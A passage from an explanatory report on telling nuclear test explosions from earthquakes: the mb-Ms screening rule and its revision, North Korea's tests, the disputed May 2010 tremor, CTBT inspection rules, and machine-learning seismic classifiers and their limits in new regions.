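They then examined how the strength of the surface waves varied with period at 16 stations, most of them outside the treaty network. The pattern fitted a fault about 6 kilometres down, sloping at 40 degrees, on which one block of rock had slid up over the other. A recording from a station about 250 kilometres away supported this explanation. Depth alone would not have ruled out a bomb, because 6 kilometres is shallow enough for one under the depth rule.

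Shallow earthquakes of this type can look like explosions. Their P waves, like those from explosions, start with an upward push at distant stations. The echo from the ground surface arrives so soon after the direct wave that the two can merge, which raises mb. The surface waves can almost vanish at certain periods, which lowers Ms. Both changes move an event towards the explosion side of the line. Ogden and colleagues still list Lop Nor among the hard cases.

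### What North Korea's tests did to the rule

An earthquake that stays on the list takes some analysts a few weeks of work. Screening out an explosion is more dangerous, and North Korea's first two tests showed that this could happen. British seismologists measured an mb of 3.94 and an Ms of 2.83 for the 2006 test, which puts it about 0.1 above the original limit, on the earthquake side. The 2009 test is also on that side. *Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive Advanced Analysis* (Murphy, Kohl and colleagues, 2010), a study for the US State Department, called the mb-Ms results for both tests inconclusive, while P-to-S ratios identified both as explosions.

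The slope of the line was a large part of the problem. The original rule can be rewritten in terms of how far Ms must fall below mb for an event to look like an explosion:

mb − Ms ≥ 2.2 − 0.25 mb.

The gap has to be at least 0.7 at an mb of 6 and at least 1.2 at an mb of 4. The rule's designers set a higher threshold for smaller explosions because they assumed that Ms shrinks faster than mb as explosions get smaller. A standard model of explosions implies that the two shrink at the same rate.

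Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers re-examined the rule in 2012 using magnitudes from 409 past underground nuclear explosions. Their revised line, as Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues (2015), in *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test*, report it, is

Ms = mb − 0.64,

which requires the same gap at every size. Here is how five real events compare with the two lines:

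| Event | mb | Ms | Original limit | Revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian test, 11 May 1998 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.05 (explosion side) | 4.36 (explosion side) |
| Pakistani test, 28 May 1998 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.93 (explosion side) | 4.26 (explosion side) |
| North Korean test, 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 (earthquake side) | 3.30 (explosion side) |
| North Korean test, 2009 | 4.62 | 3.69 | 3.58 (earthquake side) | 3.98 (explosion side) |
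| Lop Nor earthquake, 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 3.18 (earthquake side) | 3.66 (explosion side) |

The revised line puts both North Korean tests on the correct side, but it also moves the Lop Nor earthquake to the explosion side. The margin is only 0.03, far smaller than the measurement error, but the case illustrates a drawback of the revision. Below an mb of about 6.2, the revised limit is higher than the original, so the rule screens out fewer earthquakes. At an mb of 4, an earthquake now needs surface waves about 3.6 times as strong as before to be screened out.

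Anderson and colleagues describe the new slope as a recommendation made after screening at the IDC was reconsidered. In 2025 Ogden and colleagues cited the 2012 study for how well the IDC's standard measure performs. This suggests that the IDC adopted the revised line, although neither source states this outright.

### Averages that are too confident

Changing the slope was not enough. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, showed the member states' verification committee that the usual statistical test would still discard North Korea's 2009 explosion. Their corrected test calculates

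Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) ÷ √(0.15 + 0.1 ÷ n).

The numerator measures how far the event is from an average explosion, whose Ms is 1.4 below its mb. The denominator is the uncertainty. The 0.1 represents noise at individual stations, which averaging over n stations reduces. The 0.15 represents errors that all the stations share, such as those caused by unusual rock at the source, which averaging doesn't reduce.

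For the 2009 test, Ms was 3.687, mb was 4.62 and n was 27. The numerator is 0.467 and the denominator is 0.39, so Z is about 1.2. Roughly 12 percent of explosions would have surface waves at least that strong, so the event stays on the list. Without the 0.15, the uncertainty drops to 0.06 and Z rises to nearly 8. The rule would then treat surface waves this strong as practically impossible for an explosion, and screen out a real one. Analysts made a similar mistake with Soviet yields if they expected data from more stations to correct for the effect of the rock under Nevada.

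Some risk remains under the corrected figures. If explosions vary as the formula assumes, about one in 40 would still lie above the revised line, even with many stations.

Nobody fully understands why North Korea's tests produced such strong surface waves. Murphy and colleagues calculated that the release of strain already stored in the rock would have raised the Ms of the 2009 test by only 0.06, far too little to explain the anomaly. Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, says that the third test, in 2013, also had a high Ms, and that the physical basis of the rule is still not fully understood. The surface waves from India's 1998 test were upside down compared with those of a simple explosion, probably because released strain produced stronger waves than the explosion itself. If released strain can do that, it isn't obvious why the rule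 works as often as it does.

The rule is based on past tests, nearly all of them at a few sites. The countries that carried them out mostly wanted to keep the radioactive material underground and cared little whether anyone detected the waves. A secret tester would care a great deal about detection and might choose different rock or a different depth. This is another case of distribution shift, and a rule fitted to 409 explosions can still fail on a test carried out under different conditions.

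Bowers and Selby also find it attractive to look for events that don't resemble earthquakes and study those closely. Monitors have records of far more earthquakes than explosions, so they can describe normal earthquakes much better than a hypothetical secret test. The risk is that an explosion that resembles an earthquake would attract no attention. Overall, Bowers and Selby judge that no single method always works, but that a thoughtful combination is usually enough to identify a suspicious event.

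### From an unscreened event to a finding

Pearce's *North Korea* describes how the IDC passes its results to authorized users in the states that have signed the treaty. The states then do their own analysis. They can add recordings from stations outside the treaty network, satellite images and secret intelligence, none of which the IDC's screening uses. The British work on the 2003 earthquake illustrates why this matters. Countries without a centre like Blacknest can ask the IDC for technical help, but they will often depend on somebody else's interpretation.

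Once the treaty is in force, a state with doubts about an event can ask the state concerned to explain it, directly or through the treaty's Executive Council, which has 51 member states. The state concerned has 48 hours to answer. Article IV encourages governments to try this first, but they may skip it and request an on-site inspection immediately. The inspection request can use data from the treaty's monitoring network, national technical means, or both.

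The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. If the Council approves it, the inspected state cannot refuse, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The inspected state may still restrict access to sensitive places unrelated to the inspection.

The inspectors can search a single continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. According to Murphy and colleagues, the error area around the IDC's location for North Korea's 2006 test was 879 square kilometres, which would have filled most of the permitted search area. For the larger 2009 test, the error area was 265 square kilometres.

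An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and a majority of the Council can then stop the inspection. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote.

The inspectors report what they found but do not judge whether anyone broke the treaty. The Council considers that, along with whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. It can refer the matter to the conference of all member states, which can recommend collective measures. In urgent cases, the Council can bring the matter directly to the United Nations.

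### Why 30 votes

The number of votes needed to approve an inspection was one of the hardest issues in the 1996 negotiations. The United States and several allies wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them. China wanted to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The compromise was 30 votes, four more than a simple majority. Because only votes in favour count, 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining.

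Supporters of a high threshold worry about spying and harassment. An inspection brings foreign experts with instruments into what may be a military area, and thousands of unscreened events a year would give a hostile government many pretexts to request one. A request may also rest partly on intelligence that other countries cannot check. Requiring 30 votes means the accuser has to persuade governments outside its alliance, which would also make the inspection harder to dismiss as a political stunt.

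Critics reply that the Council's members will vote according to their alliances as well as the evidence. The threshold is unlikely to matter much for a large explosion at a known test site, but when an event is small and ambiguous, a government that doesn't want to offend the accused can honestly say that the evidence is inconclusive. Resolving ambiguous events is the main purpose of an inspection, so demanding strong evidence beforehand partly defeats that purpose. Delay also leaves inspectors with less evidence to find, because aftershocks die away and half of any xenon-133, one of the main gases they look for, decays in about five days.

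The treaty also lets the Council penalise frivolous or abusive requests by charging the accuser for the inspection and suspending its right to request more. This weakens the case for requiring 30 votes, though it does little about a sincere request that would also be useful for spying.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default. A surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. An easier vote doesn't guarantee inspections, because governments may also fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The quotas that the United States and the Soviet Union argued about in 1963 would at least have made some inspections routine. The CTBT doesn't limit the number of inspections, but each one begins with a public accusation.

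### What works before the treaty is in force

For now, states can use the network's data, the IDC's bulletins and their own intelligence, and question each other through ordinary diplomacy. A government that wants to clear its name could invite foreign experts to visit. But there is no Executive Council to order an inspection, and the 48-hour deadline for answering questions does not yet bind anyone. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, argues that countries that have signed the treaty are nevertheless legally bound not to test.

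Meanwhile, the CTBTO practises on-site inspections in full-scale exercises. CTBTO (2025) announced that Namibia would host the third, from 10 October to 20 November 2026, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* sets out a plan for inspectors to work from the coastal town of Swakopmund and search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, the treaty's maximum, in the surrounding Erongo Region.

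In a Kommersant interview published on 16 November, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described the exercise while it was under way. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part, including Russians. An international group had written the scenario and placed physical evidence around the area, without using any nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the governments that had asked for the inspection. Floyd said this realism was extremely useful because planners cannot foresee everything on paper.

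## North Korea's tests and the disputed event of May 2010

No treaty inspectors could visit Punggye-ri, North Korea's test site, after any of the country's six announced nuclear tests, so other governments had to judge the tests from a distance. The treaty's network recorded all six.

The IDC magnitudes used below come from *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017), where DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name. The station counts come from CTBTO pages, mainly *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) and *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). Most of the yields come from *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, a web page with the results of Yao and colleagues (2018), and the ranges include margins of error. The range for 2017 comes from Fedchenko's chapter *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish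 peace research institute.

| Test | Magnitude (mb) | Published yields (kilotons) | Network stations that detected it | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 22 | Yes, in Canada after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 5 to 10 | 61 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 8 to 18 | 96 | Yes, in Japan and Russia after about 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 7 to 16 | 77 | Inconclusive |
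| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 12 to 24 | More than 100 | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 50 to 1,000 | 134 | Disputed |

Seismic monitoring identified North Korea's tests quickly. In January 2016, the software detected the explosion six minutes after it occurred, using data from 27 stations, according to CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016), and the next day's reviewed bulletin identified the explosion as man-made. In 2013, member states had data before North Korea announced the test, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

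It was much harder to prove that the explosions were nuclear. Xenon clearly confirmed only two of the six, and a test's size was a poor guide to whether xenon would be detected. The smallest test leaked detectable gas, while the next one, about ten times as large, did not. Interaksyon's *South Korea confirms traces of radioactive gas from North Korea’s nuclear test* (2017) reports that South Korea attributed xenon found by its own detectors to the 2017 test. The CTBTO also measured raised xenon levels, but Fedchenko reports that the CTBTO could not link them unambiguously to the test. There is little doubt that the 2017 explosion was nuclear, because it was so large and North Korea announced it.

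### Separating the tests from their aftershocks

The last two tests set off small aftershocks, which let seismologists compare explosions with other events at almost the same place. Kitov and Rozhkov measured P-to-S ratios for the six tests and six of these aftershocks, which had magnitudes from 2.4 to 4.1.

The ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength clearly separated the explosions from the aftershocks at high frequencies, but not always at low ones. Between 6 and 12 hertz at Ussuriysk in eastern Russia, the ratios were 3.0 to 3.9 for the explosions and 0.6 to 1.3 for the aftershocks. Between 1 and 2 hertz at a South Korean station, the explosions' ratios of 0.5 to 1.0 fell entirely within the aftershocks' range of 0.3 to 1.0.

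The choice of station also mattered. At Mudanjiang in north-eastern China (station code MDJ), four of the five tests on record had high-frequency ratios above 3.2, but the January 2016 test reached only 1.18, barely above the highest aftershock ratio of 1.13. An analyst with data from only that station might have struggled to identify this confirmed explosion.

Kitov and Rozhkov combined data from three stations and calculated that the probability of confusing the explosions with the aftershocks was negligible. That conclusion is sound for these 12 events, but five or six explosions are too few to show how much explosions normally vary. Kitov and Rozhkov warn against applying the result to ordinary earthquakes in the area, some of which may look much more like explosions than the aftershocks did. The aftershocks were an unusual group. By April 2018 the CTBTO thought the largest, which came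 eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, was probably caused by a cavity collapsing.

Ordinary earthquakes have since become a bigger complication. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that identified 1,399 earthquakes near the site between 2008 and 2025. The researchers think the tests reactivated old faults, and warn that tremors years later may make it harder to tell explosion-related events from natural ones.

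### Fission products in May 2010

In mid-May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon, barium or lanthanum, although nobody had reported an explosion. Lars-Erik De Geer, the Swedish physicist who later co-wrote the reanalysis of the Vela flash, argued in 2012 that North Korea had secretly tested a nuclear device with a yield equivalent to 50 to 200 tons of TNT.

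De Geer's strongest evidence, which he describes in *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (38 North, 2015), was barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140 on a filter in Okinawa. Barium-140 forms from xenon-140, which has a half-life of 13.6 seconds. The filter showed none of the iodine that normally accompanies a release of fission products. De Geer concluded that xenon had escaped from the nuclear material within seconds and passed through something that trapped nearly everything else. A leaking underground explosion would explain both the rapid escape and the trapping.

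The xenon readings fitted this explanation less well. In *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, De Geer (2013) says that the dates he got from the xenon and from the barium and lanthanum agreed only at the edges of their uncertainties. In 2012 he had tried to solve this by proposing two tests in the same chamber, one in mid-April and one around 11 May. The idea was inspired by North Korea's announcement on 12 May that it had achieved nuclear fusion in April. He later realised that the rock, as it cooled, could trap the elements that decay into xenon and so distort the dating, and he dropped the April test.

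De Geer calls the two-test scenario his biggest mistake, at least for his credibility. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation researcher, objected in an earlier 38 North article of the same name (2015) that De Geer seemed to be fitting the scenario to the data. Lewis also wanted a closer look at other possible sources, such as Japan's Monju reactor, which had restarted on 9 May and set off several leak alarms that officials called false. De Geer replied that Christopher Wright, his co-author on Vela, had already checked the alternatives carefully and found none that worked.

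### A tiny tremor on 12 May

In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, the seismologists Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched for the explosion in recordings from Mudanjiang, 370 kilometres from the test site, covering the five days that De Geer had proposed. They found nothing and concluded that no explosion above about a ton occurred near the site on those days, unless something had muffled it.

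The earlier search window closed about nine minutes before a tremor that Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported in 2015, which occurred at 00:08:45 UTC on 12 May 2010. Richards (2015), *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, a talk that reproduces much of their paper, shows how they found it. They cross-correlated waveforms from the 2009 and 2013 tests with data for April and May 2010 from seven Chinese stations within 200 kilometres of the site. For each possible location, they shifted the recordings to allow for travel times, then averaged the correlations. The average exceeded their threshold of 0.25 at only one moment in the two months. They called the event a nuclear test with a yield of 2.9 tons.

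Other researchers found the tremor in separate recordings, so it was almost certainly real. In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues put its magnitude at about 1.5, which makes its waves roughly 300 times smaller than those of the 2006 test. They classed it as more likely an earthquake. In 2025, *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* again classed it as an explosion.

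| | Zhang and Wen (2015) | Kim and colleagues (2017) | *Reexamination* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings used to classify it | One borehole station | Mainly two stations of the Dongbei network in China | Dongbei network |
| Reference events | 2 nuclear tests, 3 earthquakes | 12 explosions, 12 earthquakes, recorded at Mudanjiang | Earthquakes and explosions from a new catalogue |
| Evidence | P-to-S ratio, mainly above 5 hertz | P-to-S ratio at 6 to 9 hertz | P-to-S ratio at each station, similarity of P waves |
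| Distance from the 2009 test | About 0.9 km | 4 to 10 km | Within 2 km |
| Verdict | Explosion | Probably an earthquake | Explosion |

### Why the same signals gave opposite verdicts

Zhang and Wen compared the tremor with only three earthquakes. Above 5 hertz, its P-to-S ratio was higher than that of any of the three, which they took as a sign of an explosion. But if the tremor was a fourth earthquake of the same general kind, it had a one-in-four chance of having the highest ratio. They also gave no fixed rule for how high a ratio had to be to indicate an explosion.

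Kim and colleagues did use a fixed rule. Their explosions included three nuclear tests, four chemical shots of one or two tons and five industrial blasts. They chose the weights that best separated these from 12 earthquakes:

D = −4.33 + 14.43r₆ − 16.77r₇ − 12.04r₈ + 45.91r₉.

Here r₆ is the base-10 logarithm of the P-to-S ratio at 6 hertz, r₇ the same at 7 hertz, and so on. A positive score indicates an explosion and a negative score an earthquake. The rule, which has an estimated error rate of 0.57 percent, classified all 24 reference events correctly and gave the May tremor a negative score.

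Kim and colleagues then read the ratios off Zhang and Wen's published graph and applied a similar formula for vertical motion alone. The formula classified the two nuclear tests and three earthquakes correctly, and it classified the tremor as an earthquake. So differences in the quality of the recordings cannot entirely explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues judged the same ratios against a larger group of earthquakes, with weights they had chosen using other events.

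The weights also make the score sensitive to the ratio at a single frequency. If P and S waves are equally strong at all four frequencies, every logarithm is zero and the score is −4.33, which classifies the event as an earthquake. Raising the ratio at 9 hertz alone by 25 percent adds about 4.45 and changes the classification to an explosion. Ratios at neighbouring frequencies usually rise and fall together, and Kim and colleagues got similar results with other frequencies, so the rule is steadier in practice than this example suggests. It still depends heavily on measurements of a signal barely above the noise.

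A more serious weakness is that Kim and colleagues trained the rule at Mudanjiang, which had no usable recording of the tremor, and applied it to other stations. They tested this kind of transfer with a temporary network of Chinese stations. A rule trained on the temporary network misclassified about half of the 12 Mudanjiang earthquakes as explosions, and the Mudanjiang rule, applied to the temporary network, misclassified two of four explosions as earthquakes. Kim and colleagues blamed poor recordings and uncertainty about what some of the events were. They may be right, but the 0.57 percent error rate still can't be taken at face value for the May tremor.

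The cut-off at zero also assumes that an explosion and an earthquake were equally likely beforehand. Under the rule's own assumptions, the score is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the observed waves are from an explosion than from an earthquake. If harmless tremors were 100 times as common there as secret tests, the cut-off should be about 4.6. De Geer's barium evidence would lower the cut-off, by an amount that depends on how much one trusts his argument.

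The evidence at high frequencies is also disputed. Zhang and Wen argued that smaller explosions can be distinguished from earthquakes only at higher frequencies, so weak separation below 5 hertz should not count as evidence against a test. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that above 11 hertz the tremor's ratios moved towards the explosion group. They replied that the known tests had even higher ratios at the same stations, and that at one of these stations the tremor's S waves were weaker than the noise at those frequencies.

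The 2025 study addressed the weakest part of the case for an earthquake, which was that Kim and colleagues had no Dongbei recordings of earthquakes. They had said they planned to repeat their analysis with reference events from the same stations. The 2025 researchers built a set of such events with a machine-learning phase picker, software trained to mark when P and S waves arrive, and checked events against satellite images. They judged each station separately because they found that the usual signs of an explosion vary with the station, the noise and the size of the event. The software only helped build the reference set, so it doesn't make the verdict more objective.

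The tremor's location is also disputed. A source within a kilometre or two of the earlier tests would fit a secret test better than one up to 10 kilometres away. Kim and colleagues argued that if the tremor had been as close as Zhang and Wen said, its waves should have matched those of the 2009 test well enough for the treaty's stations to detect it. Kitov and Rozhkov searched data from two of those stations for April and May 2010 and didn't find it. But they put their detection limit at about magnitude 1.5, the size of the tremor, so their failure to find it is weak evidence about its location.

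An explosion of three tons would also be far smaller than the 50 to 200 tons De Geer first inferred. He suggests decoupling muffled the explosion. Kim and colleagues answered that a decoupled explosion should have an even higher P-to-S ratio than an ordinary one, but the tremor's ratio was lower. The 2025 result makes a test more plausible than it was in 2017, but Lewis's 2015 verdict of "not proven" still seems about right. If the tremor was an earthquake, the barium in De Geer's analysis still needs an explanation.

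### Searching after a suspicion

A targeted search can find much smaller events than routine monitoring can, but researchers may also find harmless events and treat their timing as confirmation. Lewis recalled the Ruina panel's view that a search around a random date would have turned up corroborating evidence of "similar quality and quantity" to that found for the Vela flash.

He also worried that the matching method would find tremors in pure noise, and cited a study with about one false match a day. But the figures he quotes from it imply about one every 25 years for each template in ideal noise, and Zhang and Wen used two templates. Other networks also recorded the tremor, so the bigger concern is that it was real but not a nuclear test, and occurred at the right time by coincidence.

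A rough calculation shows how much the choice of dates matters. Zhang and Wen had about 60 days of data, or 1,440 hours. One analysis of the isotopes put the supposed explosion within a 52-hour window that includes the tremor. If a single harmless tremor had struck at a random time in those two months, its chance of landing in that window would have been

52 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 3.6 percent.

But a tremor on any of De Geer's original five days would also have looked like confirmation. Adding those days brings the total to 157 hours and triples the chance of a false alarm, to about 11 percent, even though the instruments are the same.

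This assumes one harmless tremor in two months, which may be too many. Kim and colleagues searched two years of recordings from the temporary network for signals like the May tremor and found none from the same area. At one such tremor in two years, the chance of a coincidence drops to about 1 percent. Their search could easily have missed tremors with a different wave shape, though, so the true rate is uncertain.

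North Korea's fusion announcement shows how easily a coincidence can be counted as evidence. The newspaper that carried it on 12 May would have gone to print the night before, ahead of the tremor at 9:08 a.m. Korean time on the 12th. De Geer calls the announcement the weakest link in his case.

Zhang and Wen partly guarded against coincidence by searching two whole months instead of just the suspected days. Nobody has reported a similar check on the classification. Researchers could mix the May recordings with those of other tiny events, remove the dates and ask analysts who don't know which event is in dispute to classify them all.

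## Trained classifiers for explosions and earthquakes

The seismologists who argued about the May 2010 tremor chose what to measure themselves. Kim and colleagues used the P-to-S ratio at four frequencies, so their computer had to find only five numbers: a weight for each ratio and a constant. Designers of a neural network leave much more to the computer. They supply recordings that analysts have labelled as earthquakes or explosions, and the training procedure finds patterns that separate the two groups.

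### How a network learns the difference

Many of these networks work from a spectrogram. Software cuts a recording into short windows and measures how strong the shaking was at each frequency in each window. This gives a grid of time against frequency, which a network can process much like a picture. *Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination* (Linville, Pankow and Draelos, 2019) used 40 time steps and 48 frequencies for each of three directions of motion, or 5,760 numbers per recording.

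A convolutional network slides small filters over the grid. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results, so it reacts strongly to one local pattern, such as a burst of high-frequency energy. Later layers combine these reactions into larger patterns. The last layer produces a score a for "explosion" and a score b for "earthquake", and a standard formula turns them into a probability:

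P(explosion) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The network's weights start out random, so its first answers are no better than guesses. For each training recording, the software calculates a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It goes through the training recordings repeatedly until the network's results on a separate set of recordings stop improving.

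*Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) recommends, for routine use, a neural network that is small by modern standards but still has 70,708 adjustable numbers. Nothing in the training refers to P waves, S waves or faults, so the network can use anything in the recordings that correlates with the labels. It may find useful patterns that seismologists have overlooked, but it may also learn misleading ones that hold only in the training data.

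Linville and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 13,313 earthquakes and quarry blasts in and around Utah from 2012 to 2017. Quarry blasts made up 46 percent of the single-station recordings. Both networks were right about 96 percent of the time when they used a single station's recording. When the researchers added up the probabilities from all the stations that recorded an event, accuracy was about 99 percent, after they corrected for wrong labels.

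Both networks disagreed with the analysts' labels for the same 120 events inside Utah, and a manual review found that 70 percent of those labels were wrong. The networks were also more than 98 percent accurate on earthquakes no deeper than 2 kilometres. This matters because quarry blasts happen at the surface, so a network could have scored highly just by learning to recognise shallow events.

Kharita and colleagues set a harder task in the US Pacific Northwest. Their models had to sort recordings into earthquakes, explosions, noise and "surface events", which are mostly rockfalls and avalanches near volcanoes. They compared neural networks with random forests, which used hand-designed measurements. The test set had 2,000 recordings of each type.

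| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best random forest | 65 hand-designed measurements | 89% |
| Shallow network | Waveform | 84% |
| Deeper network | Waveform | 92% |
| Shallow network | Spectrogram | 94% |
| Deeper network | Spectrogram | 92% |

The best network made a little over half as many mistakes as the best random forest. But one of the two waveform networks did worse than the forest, so replacing hand-made measurements with a neural network doesn't guarantee an improvement.

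### Quarry blasts in place of nuclear tests

Neither study included a nuclear explosion. In the 2026 published version of their study, Kharita and colleagues estimate that about 99 percent of their "explosions" were probably quarry blasts. Researchers use quarry blasts because mines produce thousands of them, while the only announced nuclear tests this century are North Korea's six. Treaty verifiers worry most about tests much smaller than those, and nobody has a collection of confirmed modern examples of such tests to train on.

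A mine blast can differ from a nuclear test in ways that matter to a classifier. Miners often use ripple firing, in which many charges go off one after another, while a nuclear device releases its energy all at once. A network trained only on mine blasts may learn features specific to mining. Kharita and colleagues found that the hour of the day was among the most useful inputs to their random forest, because people usually set off explosives in the daytime. Using the hour is sensible for a regional earthquake catalogue, but it reflects working hours rather than how an explosion affects rock.

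Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, used better stand-ins. They collected recordings of single underground chemical shots from four projects in the western United States:

| Project | Shots | Recordings of shots | Recordings of earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada test site, in granite | 5 | 149 | 2,216 |
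| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 4,394 | 3,297 |
| Mount St. Helens, Washington | 23 | 1,652 | 26,751 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 2,307 | 4,047 |

The researchers cut each explosion recording at 21 random starting times, which gave them 178,059 training and test examples. This trains a network to ignore exactly when a recording starts, but all the examples come from just 90 shots. None of the shots was larger than magnitude 2.3, which is far smaller than even North Korea's first test.

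Classifiers can also be trained on data from older nuclear tests. Kong and colleagues note that in 1990 Dowla, Taylor and Anderson trained a neural network that separated earthquakes from nuclear tests in Nevada with 97 percent accuracy. But the tests all took place at one site, where crews buried the devices in similar ways, so a model can score well on such data by learning features of that site.

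In *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification*, Kassa and Dugda (2025) trained several models on 460 events in the western United States, 160 of them nuclear tests. Their random forest identified every nuclear test in the test set. However, their data includes each event's latitude, longitude, date and catalogue number. A model given the coordinates could learn that events at a certain spot in Nevada are nuclear tests, which wouldn't help it recognise a test somewhere else. Kassa and Dugda don't report how well the forest does without the coordinates, so its perfect score on nuclear tests is very weak evidence that it can recognise a nuclear explosion from its seismic waves.

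Leaving out the coordinates doesn't fully solve this, because waves from the same place follow the same paths and are altered by the same rock. Barama (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, a presentation at a CTBTO conference, therefore puts all the data from any one location or nuclear test in either the training set or the evaluation set, never both. This gives a more realistic score, but it doesn't add examples of small tests at new sites.

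The treaty also needs classifiers that work at longer distances than most research covers. Arora and Le Bras (2022) point out in *Teleseismic Discrimination Using Deep Learning* that most studies use stations within a few hundred kilometres of the event, while a sparse global network often has none that close. They adapted existing neural networks to signals from more than 2,000 kilometres away.

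### When the rock or the blast changes

Researchers usually pick their test events at random from the same collection as the training events. Linville and colleagues did this, and noted that splitting the data by date might have shown more directly how the networks would perform in real monitoring. They also expected that the networks might need retraining for new mines or blasting methods.

Kong and colleagues tested three models in a new region: a network that used only waveforms, a simple model that used only the P-to-S ratio at one station, and a combined model that used both. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen explosion gets a higher explosion score than a randomly chosen earthquake. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

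The waveform network reached 0.99 on regions it was trained on, and the ratio alone reached 0.872. This means the network put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order, and the ratio about 13. Adding the ratio to the network made almost no difference. Kong and colleagues then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each region. The waveform network got much worse in the new regions, while the ratio got only slightly worse. The combined model also got much worse but still did best.

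The ratio seemed unnecessary in the test on familiar data, and its value showed only in the test on unfamiliar data. The in-region score of 0.99 may also be too high. Kong and colleagues describe a random split of the data, and if recordings of the same explosion ended up in both the training and test sets, the network was tested partly on events it had already seen. The 0.872 probably understates the ratio's performance slightly, because the ratio works best as an average over many stations.

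Other measurements also suggest that classifiers lose accuracy in new regions. A network trained in Fujian, a province in south-eastern China, correctly classified 94.9 percent of individual recordings from that province in 2023. Its accuracy fell to 85.9 percent in Shandong, farther up the coast, and 87.9 percent in Utah, so its error rate more than doubled in both places. Maguire and colleagues trained networks on several American regions in 2024. According to Kharita and colleagues, these networks correctly classified about 90 percent of single-station recordings from regions not used in training. That is good for a new region, but studies that test networks in their training region often report more than 95 percent.

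Maguire also helped compare neural networks with P-to-S ratios at the Kiruna mine in Sweden, in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025). A network trained on local data was at least 90 percent accurate at telling apart earthquakes, mine blasts and other mining-related events, two types at a time. The P-to-S ratio did not reach 90 percent. A network trained in the United States was less than 90 percent accurate on Kiruna's earthquakes and blasts.

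It isn't clear what caused the drop, because both the rock and the type of explosion had changed. The American training explosions were single shots near the surface, while the Swedish ones were ripple-fired blasts 800 to 900 metres down. A secret test in a new place would also differ from a treaty verifier's training data in both geology and source, and a researcher who had studied only one of these changes could not predict the resulting drop.

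More varied training data can help a classifier with some unfamiliar events while making it worse at others. In the Pacific Northwest comparison, the shallow spectrogram network had the best score on data from the region. But it mistook many landslides and avalanches from a global catalogue for explosions, and confused explosions recorded at close range with surface events. Kharita and colleagues added 1,866 recordings from the global catalogue and 2,502 of nearby explosions to the training data. The retrained network was better at classifying the landslides but still struggled with the nearby explosions, which the original had handled better. They recommended the deeper network, which had scored two points lower on the regional data, because it performed better on unfamiliar data.

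A classifier can also be retrained on data from the new region. *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*, a conference abstract, describes this as one way to get high performance across regions if the new region already has a catalogue of labelled events. A verifier could find labelled earthquakes and mine blasts almost anywhere, but a country that has never tested a nuclear weapon has no labelled nuclear explosions. Even where events can be labelled, collecting the labels takes time, as the CTBTO found when changes to its own stations made a classifier for false events less accurate.

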